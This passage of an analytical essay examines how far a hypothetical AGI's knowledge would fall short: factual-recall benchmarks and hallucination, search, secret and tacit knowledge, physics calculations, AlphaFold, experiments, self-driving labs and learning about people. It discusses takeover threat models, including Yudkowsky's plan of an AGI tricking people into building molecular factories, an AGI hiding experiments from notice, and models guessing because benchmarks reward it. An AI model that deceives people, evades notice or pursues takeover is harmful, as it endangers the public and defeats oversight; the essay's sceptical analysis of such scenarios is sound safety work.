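Instructions also affect how often a model answers. When Epoch asked the questions without any added instructions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 per cent of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 Epoch added a sentence telling models to guess, and the average refusal rate among the models it retested fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. Epoch's scores therefore now measure what a model can recall, but hardly measure whether it can tell when it doesn't know.

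Scores have risen fast on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which measures both. The table gives the first results and the leaders in two later rankings, followed by results from the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Date | Highest index | Highest accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | Jackson and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | Artificial Analysis |
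| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Artificial Analysis |
| October 2026, v1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | Artificial Analysis |

In November 2025 only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because version 1.1 of the test has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on this version, so the change probably hides some of the progress. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the scores, since results on the published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

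The index and accuracy can disagree, as a comparison from April shows. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026), a news report, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, which means about 57 right answers and 37 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36 per cent and an index of 26, which together imply about 46 right answers and 20 wrong ones. GPT-5.5 gave more right answers, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones.

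Newer models have improved on both counts. Gemini 4 Carbon's index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it gets about 59 questions in 100 right and fewer than 5 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong on the 2025 test. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model, at 4 per cent, but seems to answer fewer questions as a result. Its index is not among the top three, so it cannot have got more than about half the questions right.

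When Carbon does answer, it is right about 93 per cent of the time, which is still too low for a plan that needs 20 such answers to all be right. Most plans don't depend on so many obscure facts, and a system that recognises which ones it lacks can look them up. Even so, no present model has all public data in memory, as Nintil assumes an AGI would at the start.

The 2025 results are also relevant to the distinction between intelligence and knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its score. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored higher than several newer models that beat it at most other tasks.

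### Why models guess

A model's probabilities may be well calibrated even when its answers are not. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but the match was noticeably worse after the further training that turned it into an assistant. The pretrained model evidently had some information about what it did and didn't know, and later training made that information harder to read from its answers.

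"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess when they are unsure because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

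p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above 90 per cent. The Omniscience Index deducts one point, which implies a threshold of 50 per cent. A model trained to maximise it would give answers to which it assigned a probability only slightly above 50 per cent. That may be acceptable in a quiz, but a planner who will lose everything after one mistake needs a far higher threshold.

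The first half of this account has stronger support than the second. It is a theorem about models straight after pretraining, although it assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that one can't be inferred from others. A minister's birthday is arbitrary, but a reasoner can often infer something about a factory's output from its size, suppliers and electricity bill. The second half is a claim about what developers reward. Falling hallucination rates fit this claim, since Artificial Analysis now bases two-thirds of this test's weight in its overall ranking on accuracy and one-third on avoiding hallucination. But developers also had other reasons to reduce errors, such as customer complaints, and could penalise wrong answers in training regardless of how public rankings were scored.

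Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied that it didn't know would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for anything else. It is harder to make a model cautious while keeping it useful, and a model that declines 82 per cent of factual questions leaves too many unanswered to be useful.

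### What search adds

A model with a search tool can find information from after its training cutoff. It writes a query, a separate program runs it and returns some pages, and the model reads these along with the original question before it answers. Its weights do not change, so the new information is available only while the text is in its context, unless it saves a note for later. A model can use other tools in the same way to query a database, read a sensor or run a calculation.

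Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports scores for three models from late 2025. On questions they had to answer from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 per cent, GPT-5 55.8 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6 per cent. On questions where they could search, they scored 83.8, 77.7 and 73.2 per cent. The two sets of questions differ, so the increases don't measure exactly what search contributed, and part of Claude's low score from memory may reflect refusals. But the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 46 points to 11, which suggests that search makes up for much of what a model hasn't memorised.

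Being able to look things up does not solve every problem. On a third set of tasks, which tested whether a model's answers stayed faithful to a document it was given, none of the three models reached 70 per cent. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs knowledge to search well. If it doesn't recognise an acronym, it may look for the wrong thing, and if it is too sure of a wrong answer, it may not search at all. A more capable system could be expected to overcome most of these limits on using the public record, but it would still lack facts that the record doesn't contain.

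### What no public record contains

Every question in these tests has a published answer, because otherwise nobody could mark it. Even a perfect score would therefore leave open how much a system knew about the following:

- Trade secrets, such as the exact settings of a machine that makes chips. Somebody has usually written these down, so access to the company's files would supply most of them as fast as the system could read.
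- Classified facts, such as the weaknesses that an army's own engineers have found in its missiles. Access would supply these too, though states guard them closely and some go out of date within hours. A stolen copy may also be worthless without the key. As Kalai and colleagues note, even a superhuman AI cannot violate the laws of computational complexity, which is what good encryption relies on.
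- Unwritten practice, such as how an experienced operator knows from the sound of a pump that it is about to fail. Emails and recordings contain traces of it. For the rest, a system would have to watch people, question them or try the work itself.
- The present state of a particular machine or office, such as which valve sticks this week or who is covering for a manager on leave. Access is enough where a sensor or a calendar already records the fact, and has to continue because the fact will change. Elsewhere, somebody or something has to go and look.
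- Facts that nobody has yet discovered, such as whether an untried drug is safe. No existing file contains them. A system might infer some by combining results that people have never put together, but others require new observation or an experiment.

Privacy and security rules may keep still more knowledge out of training data. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, reports that *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses several of these points to argue that AI will take decades to transform society. One of the paper's examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The developers had not captured whatever made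 those hospitals different.

Second Thoughts gives an example of a missing fact that nobody knew beforehand. Waymo's self-driving cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night when they crowded into a car park where they waited between trips. The company could not have learned this from any document, because no such car park had existed before, but anyone who spent a night there would have noticed it.

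These cases are better evidence that a gap would exist than that it would last for decades. Permissions or security would keep trade secrets and many facts about the present state of an office from an AGI, but it could absorb them very quickly once it had access. Owners who want useful work from an AGI have a strong reason to grant that access. Nintil observes that a small data centre in the Amazon jungle, or in seventeenth-century London, could do very little however capable it was, while modern societies conduct much of their business over networks that an AI could use. Unwritten practice takes longer to learn, but copying could partly offset this. The essay in Second Thoughts mentions a suggestion by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company could make a million copies of an AI equal to its best engineers, including their tacit knowledge, so that only the first would need to learn it.

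The AGI would also have to access the right facts. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" does so when somebody asks it a question, but an AGI planning to use a factory would itself have to think to ask about the valve.

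## Which facts about the physical world require experiments?

Someone can find out whether a valve is sticking by going to look at it, but nobody can observe whether an alloy that has never been made would crack in the cold. An AGI would have to calculate the answer or get someone to make the alloy and test it. Calculation is usually much faster, and physicists have known the laws that govern ordinary matter for about a century. But calculations from those laws are often too slow or too inaccurate to replace the test.

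### What the laws of physics leave out

The physicist titotal, who doubted that an AI could deduce relativity from a falling apple, grants in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* that an AI with internet access could simply look up every law of practical use. Using the laws is much harder. The post's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and affects how solar cells and transistors work. In principle it follows from one equation, which Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926:

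Ĥ|Ψ⟩ = E|Ψ⟩

Here Ψ describes all the electrons at once, E is their total energy, and Ĥ represents their motion and the forces on them. Every electron repels every other, so nobody can solve the equation exactly for one electron at a time. The direct method is to divide space into K points along each of its three dimensions and store a number for every possible arrangement of N electrons:

numbers to store = K^(3N)

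One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Describing the quantum state of those electrons on a grid with only ten points in each direction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so a computer with a million times more memory could handle only two more electrons.

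Chemists and physicists therefore use approximations. LDA, a common and fast one, treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud, and it often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. GW represents the forces between electrons better but takes longer. To illustrate the computing time, titotal supposes that a supercomputer needs one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons.

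| Electrons | Time with LDA | Time with GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

These times grow as the third and fourth powers of the number of electrons. That is far slower than exponential growth, but the calculations still soon become impractical. GW isn't exact either. In a 2006 comparison that the post reproduces, it missed the measured band gap by 8 per cent for diamond, a very simple crystal, and by 11 per cent for zinc oxide. Researchers know the size of those errors only because they had also measured the band gaps experimentally.

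Even a perfect calculation would describe only ideal silicon, while a real block has its own temperature, flaws and impurities. Its band gap depends on what is in it, and finding out what it contains requires a measurement.

Rough calculations can still replace many experiments. Materials scientists who start with thousands of candidates may use a quick simulation to reject 90 per cent of them, apply a slower, more accurate one to the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. Errors matter less when the simulation only has to narrow the list. An AGI would presumably do the same with better approximations, so it would still run experiments, but fewer than people do.

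Readers of the post thought it underrated what better approximations could achieve. A problem that is intractable in general may be easy in the case that matters, so a theorist who cared only about diamond could look for a shortcut that works for diamond. One reader said he expects to lose to Magnus Carlsen even though he doesn't expect Carlsen to play perfect chess. titotal replied that some limits are mathematical and that nobody yet knows where they lie for these problems. Quantum computers might move those limits, since they may be able to solve some problems of this type efficiently. Until the limits are known, there is little reason to be confident either that a superintelligence could calculate any property it needed or that it couldn't.

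### How much AlphaFold found in existing data

The best evidence for the optimists is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could easily read the order of the amino acids but struggled to work out the shape. Simulating the forces between the atoms step by step takes an enormous amount of computing, for reasons much like those in titotal's example.

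In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any earlier method. It had learned from known shapes and compared each new protein with its relatives in other species, rather than solving the physical equations. If two distant parts of the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. Much of this information had been in public databases for years before any program could extract it.

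But the databases existed only because of experiments. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that dates from 1971. Scientists had worked out those structures mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and a difficult one could take years. An AGI could repeat AlphaFold's success quickly in any field that already has a similar archive, but many fields don't. titotal notes that machine learning models in materials science are often trained on the results of approximate calculations, and a model trained this way can't be more accurate than the approximation.

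Predicting a natural protein's shape is also easier than designing a new machine out of proteins. Nikita Sokolsky's forum post *Contra EY* points out that AlphaFold gave one stable shape for each protein, although real proteins move and change shape with conditions such as acidity. AlphaFold also left out metals and other molecules that attach to a protein, and could not predict how several proteins fit together. Later versions have removed much of the last two limits. DeepMind has since built AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins that stick to a chosen target. DeepMind still had to test the designs in a laboratory because only some worked.

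### The dispute over trial and error

Sokolsky was replying to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that an AGI would kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's account, an AGI with internet access could order custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories and get an unsuspecting person to combine them into a simple molecular factory, which would build more advanced machinery. He says AlphaFold embarrassed critics who had said that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold.

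Sokolsky objects that this plan tacitly assumes inventions work without much trial and error. He notes that Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both teams built on decades of earlier work. Technologies that began with almost nothing took much longer. By his count, mass-produced aeroplanes took 27 years, mRNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass production, and the atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's paper on relativity. Sokolsky expects an AGI to need decades as well, because it would at first depend on people to carry out its experiments.

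Other critics cite recent military projects. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to full-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Both projects took many times longer than the P-80, although their designers had far better computers.

Much of the time in these figures was not spent waiting for experiments. Nobody was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1905, and the first bombs came less than seven years after physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Large defence projects also spend years on budgets, contracts and changes of requirements. Historical durations are therefore a poor guide to the minimum time needed, although they do show that complicated machines rarely work at the first attempt.

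A design needs less testing if its behaviour is easier to calculate. The engineers of the Manhattan Project were so confident in their uranium bomb that they never tested a complete one before the attack on Hiroshima, but they insisted on testing the plutonium bomb, whose mechanism was much harder to calculate. An AGI that wanted to avoid experiments would look for designs whose behaviour it could calculate, as Bostrom suggested with his Lego bricks. Nobody knows whether a molecular factory could be such a design, and titotal thinks it very unlikely. Yudkowsky's plan requires predicting how the first machine will behave, then what it builds, and so on up to human bodies, and the uncertainty in each prediction carries into the next. titotal puts the chance that at least one step can't practically be calculated above 99 per cent, but adds that this doesn't rule out every other plan.

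An AGI that had read every scientific paper could draw conclusions that people had missed, but it might still need new data, because researchers collect data to answer their own questions. A new theory often makes its distinctive prediction about something nobody has thought to measure, so testing the theory requires a new measurement. A common estimate is that experiments would delay an AGI by only months, on the assumption that its reading would leave few questions open. That estimate is plausible for a project that needs a few short experiments. For one that needs many long experiments in sequence, little supports it beyond the hope that a clever enough planner would find another way.

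### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to be a biologist, has tried to say more exactly what intelligence can't speed up. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), applies the same reasoning to intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Five things could still hold it back:

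- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the result of an earlier one.
- A lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them.
- Complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
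- Human constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei assumes an AI that respects the fourth kind of limit. An AI willing to break laws could skip a clinical trial's paperwork, but it would still have to wait for the patients to respond to treatment. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces a slower animal test.

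For biology, he guesses that such an AI could make 50 to 100 years of human progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. A small number of people make these discoveries repeatedly, which he takes as a sign that skill matters more than luck or money. One of his examples is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it for general gene editing. Smarter researchers might have realized this sooner, although biologists spent some of those years on experiments to find out what CRISPR did in bacteria.

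Amodei is very sceptical that an AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten, which is the same average rate. The one-year case is harder because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them with improvements, so every line of research has a delay before it yields anything. Running a thousand lines of research in parallel multiplies the total output after ten years but doesn't make the first results arrive much sooner. For the knowledge gap, this delay may matter more than the total, because an AGI that needs one particular technology to carry out a plan gains little from 999 other projects that finish at the same time.

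### How much time can better experiments save?

Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, and two of those years are serial time spent on tests. If an AGI does everything else s times faster, the programme takes 2 + 8/s years, and the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 10 / (2 + 8/s)

Thinking ten times faster makes the programme about 3.6 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it about 4.8 times faster. The speed-up never reaches 5, however fast the thinking becomes, because the two years of testing remain. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law.

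Running tests in parallel could shorten the two years, however. Suppose they consist of eight three-month tests, each with two possible results that lead to different next tests. A researcher could run one test at a time and use each result to pick the next. With more laboratories, the researcher could run the first test and both possible second tests at the same time, then discard the second test that the first result makes irrelevant. Completing k steps in the time of one takes 2^k − 1 tests.

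| Steps covered at once | Tests needed in total | Testing time | Limit on speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 years | 5 times |
| 2 | 12 | 1 year | 10 times |
| 4 | 30 | 6 months | 20 times |
| 8 | 255 | 3 months | 40 times |

Halving the testing time takes only four extra tests, but the last row takes about 32 times as many tests as the first. The method also requires the researcher to foresee every possible result, and experiments are often most useful when they produce a result that nobody foresaw. It also fails if the second test needs a material that only the first can supply. An AGI that had to hide its work would probably prefer eight tests to 255 because, as titotal points out, every experiment is another opportunity for somebody to notice.

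Better design can also shorten the individual tests. Clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternative, and it takes a lot of patients to detect a small difference. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients in each of two groups is:

n ≈ 16 / d²

The number of patients a trial needs depends on the drug's effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' average results divided by the typical spread among patients. A trial needs about 400 patients in each group for a weak drug with a d of 0.2, and about 25 for a strong one with a d of 0.8. Amodei argues on similar grounds that a more intelligent designer would have shorter trials because its drugs would work better. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. But needing fewer patients doesn't shorten the wait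 for a slow disease to progress. Checking directly that a drug prevents illness for ten years takes ten years, and researchers could check sooner only if they found an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

Manufacturing also takes time. According to a forum comment that Sokolsky quotes, turning raw materials into finished chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks, even in a factory that already has the right machines. The commenter can easily imagine a superintelligence cutting this to perhaps ten weeks or even one, but it would first have to design, build and install faster machines. Even highly automated factories need people to supply materials, adjust the machines and finish the products, so an AGI couldn't get something new made just by breaking into a factory's network.

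### Can an AI guide inexperienced hands?

An AGI that needs experiments but can't physically perform them could hire people or persuade them to help. Trained scientists would understand the work and might object to it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could help people with almost no laboratory experience. They recruited 153 people and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five biology tasks. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet.

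Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Of these tasks, growing cells had the highest success rates, 69 per cent with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may have helped a good deal or done slight harm.

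So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the observed rates, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices, and somewhat better evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most of them into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

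Hong and colleagues find some signs that a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description. But growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, was easier than they predicted. The models did worse on a task that required analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, where they often gave wrong answers. These were errors of explicit knowledge, and newer models may well make far fewer of them. Novices also used the models unevenly. 40 per cent never uploaded a picture of their work, so the models often gave advice without seeing what had gone wrong, whereas an AGI directing the work itself would ask for pictures.

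### What autonomous laboratories have achieved

An AI can also run experiments through robots. A self-driving laboratory runs an experiment, analyses the result and chooses the next experiment with little or no human help. A-Lab, an early example from 2023, made about forty inorganic compounds in 17 days, according to the review *Materials Informatics* (2026), though other chemists have disputed how many of them were new. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, gives a success rate of 71 per cent for this kind of autonomous synthesis. It also estimates that a discovery typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from laboratory to commercial product, so even a very fast laboratory speeds up only the beginning of the process.

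Most such laboratories can run only the procedures their engineers built in. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build the procedures as well. A person supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and a way to control each device. The AI then makes a detailed computer model of the room, works out the necessary movements in the model and tries them on the real equipment.

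In the main demonstration, the system sent 236 commands to a robot that filled a plate of 96 small wells, and a robotic arm then moved, sealed and loaded the plate in 19 stages. The wells contained 48 different mixtures for making quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles that glow, and an instrument monitored them all for eight hours. Testing the mixtures one at a time would have taken 16 days. Testing them in parallel saved nearly all of that time but could not shorten the eight hours of monitoring. The chemistry was already well known, and people prepared the starting solutions and approved the plan.

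The system also modeled an unfamiliar chemistry platform with 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes, using published files, photographs and the device controls. After some physical trials, it predicted when liquid or gas would reach a sensor in 12 new tests of five to ten minutes each, and every prediction was accurate to within 1.4 seconds. A new AGI would have to learn thousands of local facts of this kind. A present-day model learned some of them in hours because it could use the machine's sensors to detect its errors.

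The system had more trouble where it lacked such sensors. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so it couldn't distinguish failure from success. Its computer model was accurate enough for moving a plate across the room but not for pushing it into a tight slot, which the arm managed only once it could sense the forces on its gripper. Bai and colleagues report that camera images alone could not establish how deep a needle should go into a vial, so a human operator had to help. People also had to step in when the system's AI agents disagreed and kept repeating the same arguments. The most ambitious demonstration, in which a robot carries samples between the floors of a building, was only simulated. The researchers have not yet measured how much human work the system saves.

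Once a procedure works reliably, the system stores it as an ordinary program that runs without the language model. Other laboratories could copy the program in seconds, but they would still have to test it on their own equipment, because the arm can miss a slot that is a few millimetres out of place.

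## How well could it learn about people and institutions?

People become experts mainly through feedback, which can be slow and unclear when they are judging other people. A sensor can detect within seconds that a robotic arm has missed its slot, but someone who misjudges a minister may not find out for years, and even then may not know whether the judgement was wrong or the minister's circumstances changed. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala used research on human experts to ask how quickly an AI could become one.

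On this account, experts depend on mental representations, which are learned patterns they use to interpret a situation, predict what will happen next and decide what to do. In one of Sotala's examples, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot for such a small fire, and too quiet for one that hot. Something felt wrong to him, so he ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Sotala's explanation is that he had automatically compared this fire with the many others he had seen. Novices have to reason through the same scene step by step, and often go wrong because they don't know which details matter.

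Practice builds these patterns only if the learner can tell good attempts from bad ones. Otherwise he may repeat the same mistakes for decades while believing he is improving.

### Where experience produces experts

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which experienced people do and do not perform well, and Sotala reprints the list. The good performers include weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots, accountants and livestock judges. The poor performers include clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. Almost all of the poor performers have to judge what people are like or what they will do.

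Weather forecasters use the same kinds of measurement every day and soon learn whether it rained, while intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer.

Although Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Gary Klein its successes, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert must work in a *valid domain*, where observable cues are reliably connected to outcomes, and must have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A valid domain can still be uncertain. The 2016 draft of Sotala's paper quotes their examples of poker and warfare, where the best moves improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. Kahneman and Klein put the validity of long-term political forecasts at practically zero.

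The table applies the two conditions to three tasks that an AGI with large ambitions would probably have to master.

| Task | How reliable are the cues? | When does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Fairly reliable for routine purchases, much less so for a treaty that nobody has negotiated before | Within hours for a purchase, though the other side's limit usually stays hidden |
| Running an organisation | Good for stock and schedules, poor for hiring and strategy | Within days for stock, after years for strategy |
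| Judging political reactions | Partly reliable for familiar measures such as a tax rise, poor for an unprecedented threat | Polls take days, while a government's response may take months and happen only once |

Bargaining shows how much an AI could gain from numbers alone. Suppose a machine part is worth £100 to a buyer, and that 40 per cent of sellers would accept £65, 80 per cent would accept £75 and 95 per cent would accept £85. The buyer's average gain from an offer is:

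gain = (value − offer) × chance of acceptance

This comes to £14 for the lowest offer, £20 for the middle one and £14.25 for the highest. A person who buys three parts a year will never learn those acceptance rates. An AI that buys for a thousand firms could try each price on 400 sellers, perhaps in a day, and learn each rate to within about five percentage points. But it can't use this method to learn how a particular government will respond to a particular offer, because it can't make that offer 400 times.

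Organisations are harder to learn about because few of their results have a single cause. Sotala cites Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied expertise and listed business managers among the workers whose performance has no objective measure. A small shop is an exception because its takings are known every evening. Some companies have already let AI systems run one as a test.

However, Shanteau's second list describes human judgement and may be a poor guide to a machine's limits. Since the 1950s psychologists have found that simple statistical formulas often match or beat clinicians and parole officers at predicting what people will do. The experts had useful cues but combined them inconsistently. Sotala also points out that validity depends on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory they could use to decide what to measure, and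 he suggests that individual human behaviour could become more predictable in the same way. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike the weather, can change their behaviour when they hear a prediction.

### Learning from other people's records

Even if live feedback on people comes slowly, an AI might learn about them quickly from records. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world and that interaction takes time. Sotala replies that recorded events can provide feedback too. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They cover up the grandmaster's next move, guess it, then look. An AI could likewise predict each reply in an email thread or a recorded meeting before seeing it, and could work through millions of such records at once.

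Sotala accepts that an AI can't rely on self-play to learn about people, as it can with chess. Its simulated people would be only as accurate as its current understanding of real ones, so it needs outside data to check its predictions. He thinks forums, mailing lists, videos and social media supply plenty of this data, and that the main delay is the time needed to find, download and process it. He also thinks an AI could learn more than a person from each example. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limit human intelligence, and he sees no reason why the benefits of faster learning should stop at exactly that level.

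The argument has held up well in one respect. Pretraining is very close to what Sotala described, and as a result today's models converse fluently and often tactfully.

Historical records are limited because they contain only what happened. An AI may correctly predict that a manager will refuse a request without knowing whether she would have agreed if her deputy had asked. Its predictions would work only until somebody intervened, like those of the network that predicted orbits without representing gravity. Records do contain some natural variation, as when two similar firms happen to try different approaches, and a careful reader can learn by comparing them. In most other cases, the AI would have to try both approaches and compare the results.

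The record is also selective. Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, argues that developers can train an AI well only on results they can evaluate, and that long-term strategies can only be evaluated by waiting years. Seth Herd commented that people learn wisdom mainly from stories about others rather than from their own failures, and that an AGI could read far more of these stories. Knight Lee agreed but replied that people pass on the stories that are surprising or confirm their beliefs, and leave out awkward details. Many people know a lot of history and still judge new situations badly.

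Both are probably right about different parts of the record. Memoirs and business books have all the faults Knight Lee describes. A company's complete correspondence has fewer of them because it includes the dull weeks and the projects everybody would prefer to forget, but that correspondence is private.

### Would working inside firms supply the missing knowledge?

Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* is about this kind of private, local knowledge. He objected that a central planning office would have to rely on statistics, which leave out the details that make such knowledge valuable. For example, a shipper earns his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, which he couldn't learn from a national total compiled later. An estate agent may know about little except opportunities that will be gone next week.

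Hayek argued that markets cope with this because prices summarise the relevant facts, so nobody has to collect them all in one place. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users all over the world economise, though hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek's later work put more weight on knowledge that people use but can't state.

An AI system working in thousands of firms would differ from the central office Hayek criticised because it could read the original messages instead of depending on statistics. From the emails, orders and call transcripts of a dispatcher at a haulage company, for example, it could quickly learn which lorries are free and which customers complain about late deliveries. It would be less likely to learn that one driver will work on a Saturday if the dispatcher asks him herself, since she has never written that down and may not think of it until a Saturday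 job comes up. If the company let the AI assign the jobs, the AI would find out from the driver's refusals. An AI that makes decisions therefore gets much better feedback than one that only reads, and it can try different approaches and compare them.

This would close a good deal of the gap in any firm whose work is recorded digitally. It would help less on a building site, where much less of what happens is recorded. The knowledge would also be spread across many copies of the system, each working for a different owner. What one copy reads in a customer's files doesn't reach the others, and firms generally have contracts and security rules to keep rivals from seeing those files. No single system would know what all the copies know unless the developer trained on the files or the copies found a way to share them. Even then, it would need continuing access, because some knowledge soon goes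 out of date, such as which steamer has spare room before it sails.

People may also stop sharing their knowledge once they see how it is used. A dispatcher who suspects that the AI is learning to replace her has a reason not to tell it the driver's preferences. So a narrower version of Hayek's argument still holds. A central system can now receive local knowledge in forms other than the statistics he thought it was limited to, but the people who have that knowledge still decide whether to share it.

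### Predicting one person

Individuals leave a lot of evidence about themselves. Sotala cites research from 2013 and 2015 in which programs inferred private traits from people's Facebook likes, and judged personality slightly more accurately than the subjects' friends did. No human expert would have thought of some of the cues. For example, men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual.

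Language models can predict a person's particular answers as well as their general traits. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues used an AI to interview roughly a thousand Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and asked the model to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the same people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the model would get about 68 per cent right.

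Less familiar questions were much harder. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from their answers to some 500 questions, then compared the twins with the originals in 19 new studies. The correlation between them averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Newer models may well do better at both tasks. But the idea of a valid domain would predict the difference between the two results, since opinions people have held for years are stable and well connected to everything else they have said, while reactions to something new are not.

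### Persuading one person

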